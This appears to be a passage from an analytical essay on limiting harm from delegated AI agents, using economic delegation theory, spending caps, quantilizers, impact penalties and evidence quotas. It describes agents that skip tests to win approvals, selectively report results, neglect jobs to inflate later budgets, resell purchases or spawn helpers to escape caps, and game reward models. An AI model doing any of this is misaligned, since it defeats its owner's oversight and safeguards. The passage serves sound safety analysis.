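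A low rate of cycles supports the premise that the agent has an ordering, but not the other assumptions that the guarantees need. An agent that opposes the owner or prefers extremes can still have consistent preferences. To test increasing differences directly, the owner could give the agent a fixed list of amounts and some jobs whose value she already knows, then check whether it assigns the larger amounts to the more valuable jobs. She could reuse the independently valued sample that helps her set the budget.

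The fitted model is encouraging for rankings. Where the variances are similar, inconsistent answers are most common when two options have nearly the same average utility, and mistakes between nearly equal jobs lose little value. Suppose the agent tosses a coin whenever two jobs are within $200 of each other and otherwise ranks them correctly. It then gets 18% of pairs wrong, but the loss under the ranking rises only from 0.056 to 0.061. If it got 18% of pairs wrong regardless of the difference in value, the loss would be 0.076.

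Most of the evidence concerns stated preferences, which may not match what an agent does when it spends money. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in just over 60% of cases. The two kinds of answer are therefore loosely connected, but neither involves actual spending. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the trend with size can only suggest how the newer models that have replaced them would do.

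In the same study, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives very differently depending on the country, yet the researchers note that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly. That supports Frankel's approach of using rules that don't depend on what the agent reports about its own preferences.

The researchers also report that some models have preferences that conflict with the interests of particular individuals. This is weak evidence about how an agent would act, but it makes an opposed agent harder to dismiss as a mathematical device. As models grew larger, their utilities became more alike, so an owner who uses agents from several makers should not count on their biases cancelling out.

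*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), a study of preference patterns in language models, treats the question of whether AI systems have values as unsettled. It cites the common view that a model's answers reflect only biases in its training data, not coherent values, and treats the work on fitted utilities as a serious challenge to that view.

For delegation, where a habit comes from matters less than whether it persists. An agent that overspends by $200 on every job because of its training text has a constant bias in the theory's sense. The sceptical view is more damaging if it means that the answers depend on wording or context, because the agent's bias would then differ from job to job, and Frankel assumes the same preferences in every decision.

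The method in *Utility Engineering* can't show how large that problem is for a working agent, because it pools results from both orders in which the options are presented. A model that always picked the first option would therefore count as indifferent. In the two-job example, moderate instability does limited harm. If the agent's bias varies independently between jobs with a standard deviation of $100, the loss under the budget rises from 0.042 to about 0.047.

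Preferences can also change when a developer updates a model. In an experiment, Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's utilities to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios. An owner who has measured an agent's bias would have to measure it again after an update.

### Is the worst case over all objectives too pessimistic?

If the owner guards against agents whose goals oppose hers, the max-min choice is to leave the agent no discretion, however unlikely hostility is. With a hundred jobs, she would give up 98% of the possible surplus to guard against something she might consider almost impossible. The max-min criterion is plainly too pessimistic for deciding whether to use an AI agent at all.

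*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) instead uses probabilities to represent uncertainty about an AI system's alignment and capability, and examines when delegation is still rational. It also criticises classic models of delegation for assuming that the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. The break-even figures are easier to use for an owner who cannot supply such probabilities, because she only has to judge whether the chance of hostility is above or below a threshold.

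Capability also matters in the two-job example. If the agent knows nothing about the jobs and treats two random numbers as their values, the loss is 1/8 under the budget and 1/9 under the ranking, both worse than under the fixed order. If the agent is only sometimes this ignorant and otherwise has a constant bias, either rule beats the fixed order as long as the probability of ignorance is below 1/2. The owner can therefore tolerate a much higher chance of incompetence than of hostility, especially under a budget.

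Worst-case reasoning is more useful when the owner can narrow the set of agents. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* assumes partial alignment, meaning the sender's payoff is the receiver's payoff plus a bias that depends only on the action. One of its examples is a generative AI agent whose training rewarded a style of output regardless of the facts. Lobbyists may not fit the assumption, because the policy they favour can vary with the state of the economy.

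Under partial alignment, if the receiver knows what evidence the sender can provide, the right quota lets her do as well as if she also knew the sender's preferences. She could do equally well by threatening to take the action the sender likes least unless it supplies the best evidence, but she would have to know exactly which action that was and which evidence was available. If the best evidence turned out to be unavailable, she would end up carrying out the threat whatever the sender did.

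The optimality of quotas also does not depend on the pessimism of the max-min criterion. The same paper finds that a quota is still the best kind of rule if the receiver minimises her largest regret, the gap between what she gets and what she could have got had she known the sender's preferences and evidence. He et al. use regret when the workload is unknown, and measure it against what a principal who knows the state would get.

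If the agent may be opposed, whether the owner should delegate can depend on the criterion she uses. Suppose the owner of the two-job agent thinks it could have any constant bias or be opposed, and has no probabilities for either. If she knew the agent was unbiased, she could let it spend freely and lose nothing, so a fixed order has a regret of 0.083. If she knew it was opposed, she would use the fixed order. The ranking that minimises her largest regret uses amounts of $375 and $625, and reduces that regret to 0.057. She therefore delegates, although she would not under the max-min criterion. Her typical miss is about $239 with an agent of constant bias and $375 with an opposed one, compared with $289 for both under the fixed order.

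## When does a limit on spending or actions bound the harm?

If the agent may be hostile, no rule guarantees the owner any benefit from its knowledge, but she can still limit what it costs her. Suppose that no single metered unit, whether a dollar, a call or a message, can do more than h of harm. If a cap stops the agent after K units, the total harm is at most

hK

Let Hⱼ be the harm done after j units. The total harm is the sum of the changes from each Hⱼ to the next. There are at most K changes, each no larger than h, so the total is at most Kh. This bound holds whatever the agent's objective is.

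The figure for h has to cover the worst step the agent could take after any history. Suppose the 12-call side project does $60,000 of harm, all of it on the last call. Then h is $60,000, and a cap of 50 calls gives a bound of $3 million. But the agent could finish the project only four times within the cap, for $240,000 of harm. An owner who knew every harmful plan could use the lower figure, but owners rarely know them all.

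When an agent has several caps, the bound on total harm is the sum of the bounds under each cap. An agent might have permission to spend $500, send 20 messages and change 100 files. If the harm is at most $1 per dollar spent, $1,000 per message and $50 per file, the total is at most $500 + $20,000 + $5,000, or $25,500. Removing the spending allowance would lower this by only 2 per cent. Messages account for most of the total, but they cost almost nothing to send, so a cap in dollars would hardly restrict them.

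The owner could also set one allowance for all actions and deduct the harm assigned to each. A message would use up $1,000 of the allowance and a file change $50. An allowance of $25,500 gives the same bound as the three separate caps, but lets the agent send up to 25 messages or change up to 510 files, depending on what the work needs. If the owner sets the rate for one kind of action too low, however, the agent could use the whole allowance on that action and do more harm than the bound allows.

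### A $500 purchase and a one-cent message

For ordinary purchases, h is close to one. An agent with a $500 cap that buys useless software costs the owner about $500. But h rises if a purchase can create further debts. If the agent can use its $500 as the deposit on a $5,000 investment, and the broker can collect the difference, the owner can lose the full $5,000, so h is 10. If the agent can sell borrowed shares, h has no upper limit, because there is no limit on the price it may have to pay to buy them back.

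Now suppose the agent can read a trade secret worth $2 million and send a message that costs one cent. The secret can leak only once, so the owner can lose at most $2 million from a leak, and she faces that loss under any cap that lets the agent send one message. The harm per dollar spent, h, is 200 million, and multiplying it by a $500 cap gives an absurd bound of $100 billion.

A cap therefore limits the harm only if hK is smaller than the value of everything the agent could damage. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, the case for delegation also depends on an agent's "reach", the acts available to it. Removing the agent's access to the secret reduces its reach and lowers h for a message enough for a cap to be useful. Tokens, calls and dollars are easy to count but are poor units of account for harm, because the harm from a fixed number of any of them can vary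 widely. Incidents with AI agents have shown that a few actions can do serious damage.

### One meter for many dimensions

Delegation theory mostly treats an action as a single number, such as the amount spent on a job, but an AI agent's actions are text, code and messages. A cap on emails limits only the number sent, not their recipients, claims, tone or attachments.

The constant-bias algebra still applies if the bias differs between dimensions. With amounts a₁ to aₙ, biases b₁ to bₙ, and squared errors that count equally in every dimension, the bias term becomes

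2(b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bₙaₙ)

A budget has to fix the sum in brackets, so it must weight each action in proportion to the bias. Andreas Kleiner's *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* analyses this case of quadratic payoffs and a constant bias, and the optimal budget there has these weights.

Suppose the cloud agent wants to overspend by $200 on a backup and $400 on a forecast. Under a budget for the plain total, it still moves $100 from the backup to the forecast, whatever the two jobs are worth. If we ignore limits on single jobs, the loss per job is 0.052. The right weights count each dollar spent on the forecast as two dollars spent on the backup, which lowers the loss to 0.042. If the owner reverses the weights, the loss is 0.078, almost as much as the 0.083 from ordering the agent to spend $500 on each job.

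Few owners know the direction of their agent's bias. If every direction is equally likely, a budget with any fixed weights removes on average 1/n of the squared disagreement, where n is the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, 90 per cent remains on average.

If an agent does many similar jobs and has the same bias in each, the owner can fix a separate total for each dimension, such as computing, messages and file changes. Each total removes the bias in its own dimension, and the agent can still decide which jobs get more. But the owner has to be able to list and meter every dimension on which she and the agent might disagree. She can do this for computing and storage, but nobody can list every such dimension of an email's content.

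Even when the owner knows the agent's biases, aligning its choices and bounding its harm require different weights in the budget. An agent might tend to overspend on computing but have no bias about messages, even though a message can do a thousand times more harm than a dollar of computing. The owner should then put all the weight on computing to align the agent's choices, but most of it on messages to bound the harm. One meter can do both only if bias and harm happen to be proportional; otherwise she needs at least two.

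### Caps on separate categories

When a decision has many dimensions, owners often set many limits. Galperti (2015), in *Delegating Resource Allocation*, asks when that helps. In his model, a government divides a fixed amount of resources between private consumption and several public services. It favours public spending more than society does, but it has no favourite service. Society can set caps and floors on each category.

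Capping one service frees money that the government partly spends on the others, so overspending on those gets worse. Society still does better with some cap than with none, even if it can cap only one service. A slight cap raises private consumption, which society values more than the government does, and the small distortion it causes in the mix of services does almost no harm.

The best combination of caps depends on the strength of the bias. If the bias is weak, society sets the overall cap high enough that it binds only when all services are valuable at once. The government can still overspend when a single service is unusually valuable, so the best policy also caps individual services. If the bias is strong, the overall cap always binds. Service caps then save nothing and only distort how the government divides the money. Galperti concludes that a long list of rules may indicate a mild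 conflict of interest rather than a severe one.

This gives the owner of an AI agent a reason not to add category caps merely because she worries that the agent will spend too much. She may still want them for their effect on the harm bound, which Galperti's model does not include.

### When the agent's trade-offs are unknown

Frankel's budget relies on the assumption of squared losses, which determines what an agent chooses when its favourite option is unavailable. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) drops this assumption. Its principal knows the agent's favourite action in every state but not how the agent ranks the other actions, and she judges a rule by its worst case.

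Suppose the jobs are worth $300 and $700, the agent's favourite amounts are $500 and $900, and the budget is exactly $1,000. One agent with these favourites might give the first job its favourite amount and spend $500 on each, while another might spend all $1,000 on the first. Every possible split fits some single-peaked preference, so the owner has to plan for the worst split.

Alonso and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind is worse than no delegation. An exact total turns a two-dimensional choice into a choice along a line. The agent's favourite point almost never lies on that line, and when it doesn't, the agent might pick any point on the line. The owner would do at least as well by choosing a point on the line herself. This is close to the reverse of Frankel's result, which allows biases of any size but fixes the form of the agent's trade-offs. Alonso and colleagues instead fix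 the agent's favourites and allow almost any trade-off.

They find that the best set of permitted actions is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two options in it. In one dimension, a convex set is an unbroken range. A pair of ceilings, such as at most $500 and at most 20 messages, also gives a convex set, but a rule that bans a middle range does not. Under further conditions in two dimensions, the best set has a curved boundary, so a cap on a weighted total of the two, which has a straight boundary, is not optimal.

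In one of their examples, the state is a point on a disc, the agent wants its action to match that point, and the principal wants the action scaled down by a fraction λ. If she knows the agent's trade-offs and all points are equally likely, she permits a smaller disc of radius λ/(2 − λ), which is 0.6 when λ is 0.75. If she does not know the trade-offs, she allows everything when λ is above 1/2 and nothing when it is below. She may therefore give the agent more discretion when she knows less about it, because a partial limit pushes the agent into substitutions she cannot predict.

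By the same logic, they find that if the two sides agree on enough dimensions, the principal should leave even the disputed ones unrestricted, since a limit there could disturb all the others. However, the example behind this result keeps every action between 0 and 1, so actions on the disputed dimensions can do only moderate damage. An owner should not apply the result to an agent that could do more serious damage, such as disclosing a secret.

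### What the objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell traced this kind of damage to objectives that include only some of the attributes of the world that the principal values. Because resources are limited, the agent can keep improving the attributes in its objective by taking resources from the others. They give conditions under which this lowers the principal's utility without limit.

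For a small version, let a server have 100 units of capacity, with x for serving web pages and y for security checks. The owner's utility is ln x + ln y, and she starts at 50 and 50. The agent's objective counts only x. If it moves K units from security to pages, her loss is

ln(2500/(2500 − K²))

The harm is 0.04 for 10 units, 1.02 for 40 and 3.23 for 49, and it grows without limit as K approaches 50. The nine units from 40 to 49 add more than fifty times as much harm as the first ten. The harm per unit, h, therefore depends on how many units the agent has already used, and a small cap works partly by keeping the agent where h is low.

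Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the principal can do better if she updates the objective as she goes, or if the objective can refer to the whole state of the world. A cap supports the first remedy because, if the agent has to stop after 10 units, the owner has a chance to notice the fall in security before she approves another 10.

The second remedy leads to impact penalties, in which a designer subtracts from the agent's reward a multiple of how much it has changed the world. The designer has to choose a baseline for comparison and a measure of the change. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed side effects among five research problems, as a consequence of giving a system the wrong objective.

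*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) measures how many situations the agent has made harder to reach than they would be from the baseline. Breaking a vase scores badly because no later action restores it. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner et al., 2020) measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Its penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from gathering power it does not need.

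Each baseline can cause a different problem. If the designer compares the world with its starting state, she also penalizes the agent for changes other people make, so it may block a colleague's software update. If she compares the world with what would have happed had the agent done nothing, the agent may undo its own work. Krakovna and colleagues built a small test in which an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. Under this baseline, the agent could collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, as the vase would have without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes the incentive to undo work, but a simple version misses delayed effects.

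Penalties also bring back the unit-of-account problem, because the designer has to decide how much reward to deduct for each unit of impact. If the deduction is too small, the agent accepts it and does the damage, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing. The penalty also reflects only changes in what the designer's description of the world includes. A leaked secret is as irreversible as a broken vase, but a penalty computed from files and server settings will not change when an outsider reads a file.

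### Staying close to trusted behaviour

An owner who cannot quantify the harm of each action may still know someone whose work she trusts. Jessica Taylor used this idea in 2016 for what she called a quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where she worked, describes the method. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, such as what a competent employee might do. It ranks the actions by its own objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to how often the employee would choose it.

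The quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the employee to take any given action, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the employee's. Suppose one in every thousand of the employee's plans would do $1 million of harm, an average of $1,000 per plan. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most $10,000. It is exactly $10,000 if all the harmful plans rank in the top tenth, as they might if the shortcuts that cause the harm also raise the score. An agent that always took the highest-scoring plan could cause $1 million of harm.

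The bound weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes at every step of a long task. If a harmful sequence has five steps and the employee takes each step independently with probability 1 in 20, she completes the sequence once in 3.2 million tasks. With q = 0.1, each step can become ten times as likely, so the sequence can occur as often as once in 32 tasks. Over T steps, the sequence's probability can grow by a factor of (1/q)ᵀ, which is 100,000 here.

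To hold the factor for the whole task at 10, the owner would need q = 0.63 at each of five steps, or q = 0.977 at each of a hundred. With a hundred steps, the agent discards only the worst 2.3 per cent of actions at each step and is barely distinguishable from the employee. If the harm of each step is independent of the others and the harms add up, the factor for the total is still 1/q, however many steps there are. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions under an assumption of this kind, and gives an algorithm that computes the policy about as easily as ordinary optimisation.

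*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. If the objective omits only harms, no other method has a better worst case than quantilization. If it may also omit very large benefits, quantilization loses its guarantee, and plain imitation is the only method that has one. The employee's record may then look safe on average only because rare successes make up for rare disasters, and the quantilizer may drop the successes while keeping the disasters.

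Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple computer games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the score measured how far a jumping robot leaned forward, when the real aim was to travel without falling. An agent trained to maximise the score exploited the flaw in every game, and the quantilizers did better on the real aim. Only the strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) clearly beat imitation of the human players, and only in the robot game. In a pinball game, the one case where the theory gave a guarantee, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. *When to use quantilization* expresses doubt that the necessary conditions hold for fully general tasks, since the employee's own actions can have large unseen effects in both directions.

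Best-of-n sampling, a widely used technique for language models, has much the same property. A model drafts n answers, and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. An answer can be picked only if it is among the drafts, so it becomes at most n times as likely as in a single draft. If one draft does c of harm on average, the chosen one does at most nc on average. The limit n is an action budget, and nc is the harm bound hK with an expected harm in place of a maximum.

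The bound is useful if the model's unselected drafts are already safe, but it grows with n. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as the number of candidate robot actions grew, selection increasingly favoured those whose predicted scores were too high. The researchers tried choosing actions at random, with odds that depended on the score. Without selection, the policy completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely. Some settings of the random method beat that by 8 to 9 percentage points, but no setting was best on every measure. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the score of answers unlike those the scoring program usually scores, because its errors are most likely there.

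Developers who train a model on a reward often limit its average departure from a trusted model instead. The usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to give an answer than the trusted one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that best-of-n keeps this below

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.40 for ten drafts. But a low average does not keep every answer close to its old frequency. Suppose the trusted model gives a disastrous answer once in a trillion times, and the new model gives it one time in a hundred. The answer is now ten billion times as likely, yet the divergence is only about 0.22.

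*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a cap on the average divergence from the trusted model protects weakly if the reward occasionally overestimates an answer by an enormous amount. The model can get a high average reward from a few such errors without improving anything else. A reward with an upper limit prevents this. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains why unusual behaviour with a high reward and little real value can appear even at moderate divergence, and proposes that the trusted model ask for help when uncertain. To bound the harm, an owner should limit how much more likely any single action can become, as quantilizers and best-of-n do, instead of limiting the average divergence.

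### Choosing the cap

Each extra unit of cap usually adds less benefit than the last, because a good agent does the most valuable jobs first, but it raises the harm bound by the same amount, h. Among the hundred jobs that need one call each and are worth between $0 and $1,000, the nth most valuable is worth $1,000 × (101 − n)/101 on average, which falls from about $990 for the first to about $10 for the last.

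Let ε be the probability that the agent does as much harm as it can, and suppose it otherwise works in the owner's interest. With B(K) for the value of the best K jobs, her expected payoff is

(1 − ε)B(K) − εhK

She should raise the cap as long as the next job's value, multiplied by 1 − ε, is more than εh.

| Chance of a harmful agent | Most harm per call | Best cap | Harm bound |
|---|---|---|---|
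| 1% | $5,000 | 95 calls | $475,000 |
| 5% | $5,000 | 74 calls | $370,000 |
| 10% | $5,000 | 44 calls | $220,000 |
| 20% | $5,000 | 0 calls | $0 |
| 5% | $2,500 | 87 calls | $217,500 |

At a 5 per cent chance of harm, halving h helps the owner more than lowering the cap. She can allow 13 more calls and still cut the bound by 41 per cent. She might halve h by removing the agent's access to sensitive files, or by requiring approval for the few kinds of call that can do the most damage.

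Some owners will not want to rely on a figure for ε. They can instead base the cap on the largest loss the firm could survive. If that loss is $50,000, the cap is $50,000 divided by h, or ten calls. The best ten jobs are worth about $9,500 out of a possible $50,000, so if the agent is harmless, this rule gives up about $40,500.

### Insuring the losses

A firm can also pay someone else to carry part of the risk. In April 2026, researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller companies proposed the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for holding money and paying claims when an AI agent fails. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes three layers. An escrow account holds the agent's fee until someone verifies the work. The company providing the agent posts collateral before the agent can access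 a customer's funds. An underwriter may also promise to reimburse the customer in exchange for a premium.

The largest possible loss is a natural amount to require as collateral. An agent that exchanges $10,000 into another currency can lose at most $10,000, so $10,000 of collateral covers the customer completely. If the agent can borrow to make an investment ten times as large, full cover takes $100,000. An underwriter who puts the chance of a total loss at 0.5 per cent would need a premium of at least $50 in the first case and $500 in the second. A cap limits the largest claim, but the underwriter still has to estimate how likely a loss is, and the researchers expect accurate pricing of agents' risks to be the main difficulty.

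The standard classes report writing as a task with little financial exposure, for which escrow is enough. That is reasonable if the only danger is a bad report. But an agent that writes reports for a firm may also read the firm's confidential files and send messages, and a refunded fee would cover little of the loss of a secret worth $2 million.

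## What if the agent can change the situation, the meter or the number of agents?

An underwriter who uses an agent's spending cap to price its losses assumes that the meter counts everything the agent does. The theory of budgets also depends on this assumption, and on the agent having no influence over which jobs need money. An AI agent with access to a firm's systems may be able to make both assumptions false.

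### Work left half done

In Frankel's model, the agent's actions don't affect what each job is worth. But an agent that skimps on database maintenance on Monday may face a larger repair on Tuesday.

Suppose the cloud agent has one job on each of two days and must spend exactly $1,000 in total. Jobs are worth $500 on average, so this is the best total if chance alone determines their value. The agent sees at the start that both jobs are worth only $300, so the budget is $400 too large. If it can't affect the jobs, it spends $500 on each, which is $200 too much each time, for a total loss of 0.08 in the squared units used before.

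Now suppose that every dollar the first job is short adds three dollars to what the second job needs. An unbiased agent does best to spend $140 on the first job, $160 less than it needs. The second job's need rises by $480 to $780, and the agent spends the remaining $860 on it. Its total loss falls to 0.032 because underfunding the first job creates a use for the surplus.

The owner's measured loss also falls, because the formula compares spending with need and puts no cost on the need itself. She would presumably mind having a damaged database. Frankel treats two payoffs as equivalent if they differ only by a term that depends on the state, on the grounds that the agent can't change that term, but here it can. If each extra $100 of need costs the owner more than a $100 miss on one job would, the neglect leaves her worse off overall.

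The budget also no longer makes agents with different biases act alike. Written out in full, the payoff of an agent with bias b is, apart from a constant,

(the owner's measured payoff) + 2b × (total spending − total need)

The budget fixes total spending but not total need. An agent with a bias of −$100 spends only $80 on the first job and $920 on the second, because extra need makes the spending it is forced to do less excessive. An agent with a bias of +$200 is content to spend $500 on each job without neglecting either.

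If the rule set a ceiling of $1,000 instead of an exact total, the unbiased agent would spend $300 on each job and have no reason to create more work. The thrifty agent would still skimp on the first day.

No cap limits the harm from neglect. The bound hK applies to the harm an agent can do with K metered units, but an agent that uses none of them can still let a database fail.

### States that depend on the past

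Economists have studied a weaker departure from Frankel's model, in which states depend on earlier states. *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information* (Escobar and Toikka, 2013) examines long relationships in which each party has a private state that follows a Markov chain, so the odds for tomorrow's state depend on today's. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, parties who care enough about the future can come as close as they like to an efficient outcome.

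In the paper's model, actions can't affect the states. A surge in visitors on Monday can make a surge on Tuesday more likely, but skimping on Monday's maintenance can't make Tuesday's repair larger. The chains are also irreducible, so every state can eventually come back. That rules out permanent changes such as a leaked secret or a lost database.

Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille (2015), in *Truthful Equilibria in Dynamic Bayesian Games*, do let actions change the odds of future states. They characterise a set of payoffs that very patient parties can reach, by reducing the problem to one-period games with transfers between the parties. This result is quite different from a budget that an owner could set for a single agent, and it doesn't fix the problem in the two-day example.

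The most direct remedy is for the owner to include the harm from neglect in what she measures. Frankel's principal can't do this, but she could have someone inspect the first job before the second begins, or charge the agent's allowance for repairs that its work made necessary.

### Choosing what evidence exists

An agent that runs tests or searches for information also affects what the owner knows when she decides. Suppose an AI reviewer examines proposed changes to the firm's software, and the owner approves or refuses each one. Sixty per cent of the changes are sound. She gains 1 by approving a sound change and loses 1 by approving a faulty one. The reviewer can run full tests, which reveal every fault, or no tests.

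If the owner approves whatever the evidence favours, she approves every untested change, because most are sound, and gains an average of 0.2 per change. With full tests, she approves only the sound changes and gains an average of 0.6. But the reviewer's training may have rewarded it for approvals. If it values each approval at more than the owner's gain from a sound change, it runs no tests, because testing would reduce approvals from 100 to 60 per cent.

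*Managing Persuasion Robustly*, which the *Journal of Economic Theory* published in September 2026, analyses this kind of problem in four steps.

1. The owner commits to a rule that links the evidence to her actions. The rule may depend on how the agent produced the evidence.
2. The agent sees the rule and chooses a method of investigation. The owner knows the least informative method the agent has, but not what else it could do.
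3. The investigation produces a result, which the agent cannot falsify.
4. The rule determines the owner's action, or the odds of each possible action.

The agent again shares the owner's payoff apart from a bias v(a), which depends only on the action a and can have any size and any shape. A quota fixes in advance the probability q(a) of each action, and then uses the evidence as well as it can within that limit. The agent's expected gain from its bias is therefore

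the sum of q(a) × v(a) over all actions

whichever method it picks. Since its choice cannot change this sum, it picks the method that is best for the owner under the quota. With a quota of 60 per cent, a reviewer that loves approvals gets the same number of them with or without tests, so it runs the tests.

The drawback of a quota is that the owner sometimes has to act against the evidence. The table gives her average gain per change under four rules, calculated from the model's assumptions. The last column shows her largest regret, allowing for both partial and full tests.

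| Owner's rule | Gain with no tests | Gain with full tests | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve whatever the evidence favours | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Approve exactly 60% | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Approve exactly 64% | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Approve everything | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Under the 60 per cent rule, the worst case is a partial test that clears about 85 per cent of changes and finds only some of the faults. The owner would like to approve every change that passes, but the quota makes her refuse some. A slightly higher quota reduces her regret in this case but increases it under another partial test, which proves just under half of the changes sound and leaves the rest looking mostly faulty, because she must approve some of those too. A quota of about 64 per cent makes the two regrets equal and minimises her largest regret.

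No rule has a lower maximum regret than the best quota. To do better, a rule would have to produce different approval rates after different methods of investigation. Some possible agent would then care enough about the approval rate to choose the less informative method and get the rate it prefers. The owner would lose more from the missing evidence than she gained from the flexibility. Asking the agent about its preferences or its methods doesn't help either.

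The theorem covers a family of criteria, in which the owner minimises the largest value of

γ × (best attainable payoff) − (1 − γ) × (actual payoff)

Here the best attainable payoff is what the owner could get if she knew the agent's preferences and methods. Setting γ to 1/2 gives regret, and setting it to 0 gives the max-min criterion. A value in between corresponds to guaranteeing the largest possible share of the attainable payoff. The best rule is a quota in every case, but the quota changes. Under the max-min criterion, an owner who can't count on any evidence should approve everything, because most changes are sound. The tests are then useless to her, so it helps her little to know that a quota is optimal.

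### When the evidence guarantee carries over

Unlike Frankel's budget, this guarantee can hold when the agent has some control over the situation. An owner can use it for an AI reviewer if she knows roughly how common sound changes are and the reviewer's bias concerns only how often it approves changes. The guarantee does not cover a reviewer that also writes the changes, because it could alter the share of sound ones.

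The quota also has to be exact. Suppose the owner approves at most 64 per cent of changes and refuses any with a known fault. The owner then approves 60 per cent if the reviewer runs full tests and 64 per cent if it runs none. A reviewer that values an approval at more than about twelve times the owner's gain from a sound change would again skip the tests.

The owner must also be able to observe which method the agent used. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* argues that this is realistic for AI systems, because the method consists of things like the instructions, sources, tools and scoring rubric, which a firm can log and audit. The theorem doesn't require the owner to know which documents mattered to the result, which is much harder to tell.

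Logging the official method is not enough if the agent can investigate further in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, then runs more in private and reveals only some of the results. If the sender could gain from selective disclosure, and the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, the sender does worse than if it could commit to running only the original experiment.

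Selective reporting makes a pass less informative to the owner. Suppose a faulty change has a 20 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If the reviewer can run the test three times independently and report only the best result, that chance rises to 49 per cent. An owner who sets her approval rule by the official pass rate would then approve too many changes. She can protect the quota by counting her actual approvals over a large batch. A misleading pass for one change then takes an approval away from another, and a reviewer that shares her aims, apart from wanting more approvals, has no reason to swap one for the other.

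### Gross and net caps

An agent may also gain resources that the meter doesn't count. Income is the simplest case. A gross cap limits all the money the agent pays out, while a net cap limits what it pays out minus what it takes in. An agent with a $1,000 cap that earns $4,000 can spend $1,000 under the gross cap and $5,000 under the net cap.

The difference grows if the agent can turn purchases back into cash. Suppose it can resell computing capacity for a fraction r of what it paid. Under a net cap of K, its total purchases can reach

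K/(1 − r)

With a cap of $1,000 and a resale value of 90 per cent, the agent can make $10,000 of purchases. It gets back $9,000 from resale, so the owner still loses only $1,000 in money. But if each purchase can do harm beyond its price, such as by sending data to another vendor, the agent has ten times as many chances to cause such harm. As the resale fraction r approaches 1, the amount the agent can buy grows without limit.

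A net cap therefore bounds the owner's financial loss if the meter counts debts as well as cash. An agent that borrows $5,000 should not get $5,000 of extra room under its cap, because borrowed money is not income. A gross cap bounds the agent's activity, but it can also stop useful work. An agent that orders the wrong server for $400 uses up $400 of its gross cap even if it gets a full refund.

Owners can create a net cap by accident. An agent with its own account, like the vaults that Fireblocks recommends, cannot spend more than the balance. If customers pay into the same account, the agent can spend those payments too. The owner can restore the gross cap by sending incoming payments to an account the agent can't draw on.

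An exact net total, which fixes spending minus income, also changes a biased agent's incentive to earn. The agent can spend a dollar more for every dollar it earns, so an agent with an upward bias has a reason to bring in money and may neglect the owner's jobs to do so. An agent with a downward bias has a reason to turn income away.

### Resources that outlast the window

A credential, such as a password or a key to a database, can remain valid long after the agent obtains it. Suppose an agent may obtain two credentials a week and each one works indefinitely. After ten weeks it could hold 20. The weekly cap limits how many credentials the agent gains each week, but its access depends on how many it holds in total. If each credential expires after three weeks, the agent never holds more than six valid ones at once.

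Stored work has a similar effect. An agent with a weekly limit of $1,500 might buy prepaid computing in quiet weeks and save it for a busy one. After ten quiet weeks, it could use $15,000 worth at once without ever exceeding the weekly limit.

Whether the owner should object to the agent storing what it buys depends on why she set the limit. A weekly reset stops the agent from saving money in light weeks to spend in heavy ones, and storage restores some of that flexibility. But if she chose a short window to catch faults before they did much damage, she needs to limit how much the agent can use each week as well as how much it can buy.

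### Caps for agents that create agents

Many AI agents can start other agents. If each agent has a cap of $100 but nothing limits their number, total spending has no limit. For example, if an agent starts three helpers, each of those starts three more, and each of the new helpers starts another three, there are 40 agents in total, and together they can spend $4,000.

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose a conservation rule. When an agent delegates work, the budgets it gives its helpers may not add up to more than its own. Total consumption by all the agents must also stay within the system's budget. Ye and Tan compared eight frameworks for building agents and found that all of them can limit iterations and running time, but none has a conservation rule. Microsoft's run budget serves the same purpose by keeping one shared count of the calls made by every agent that helps with a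 task.

The limit on total consumption is needed because the rule for helpers' budgets alone would let an agent hand out its full $100 and still spend $100 itself. Each of the four levels in the example could then spend $100, for a total of $400. To prevent this, an agent's own spending plus its helpers' budgets must fit within its cap. If that holds for every agent, the first agent and all the agents below it can't together spend more than the first agent's budget, however many there are.

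The rule works only for agents the system knows about. If an agent hires another company's agent, the owner's meter records the payment but not what the hired agent does. That one payment could then lead to as much harm as the hired agent is able to cause, and h has to cover all of it.

### Sharing a budget among helpers

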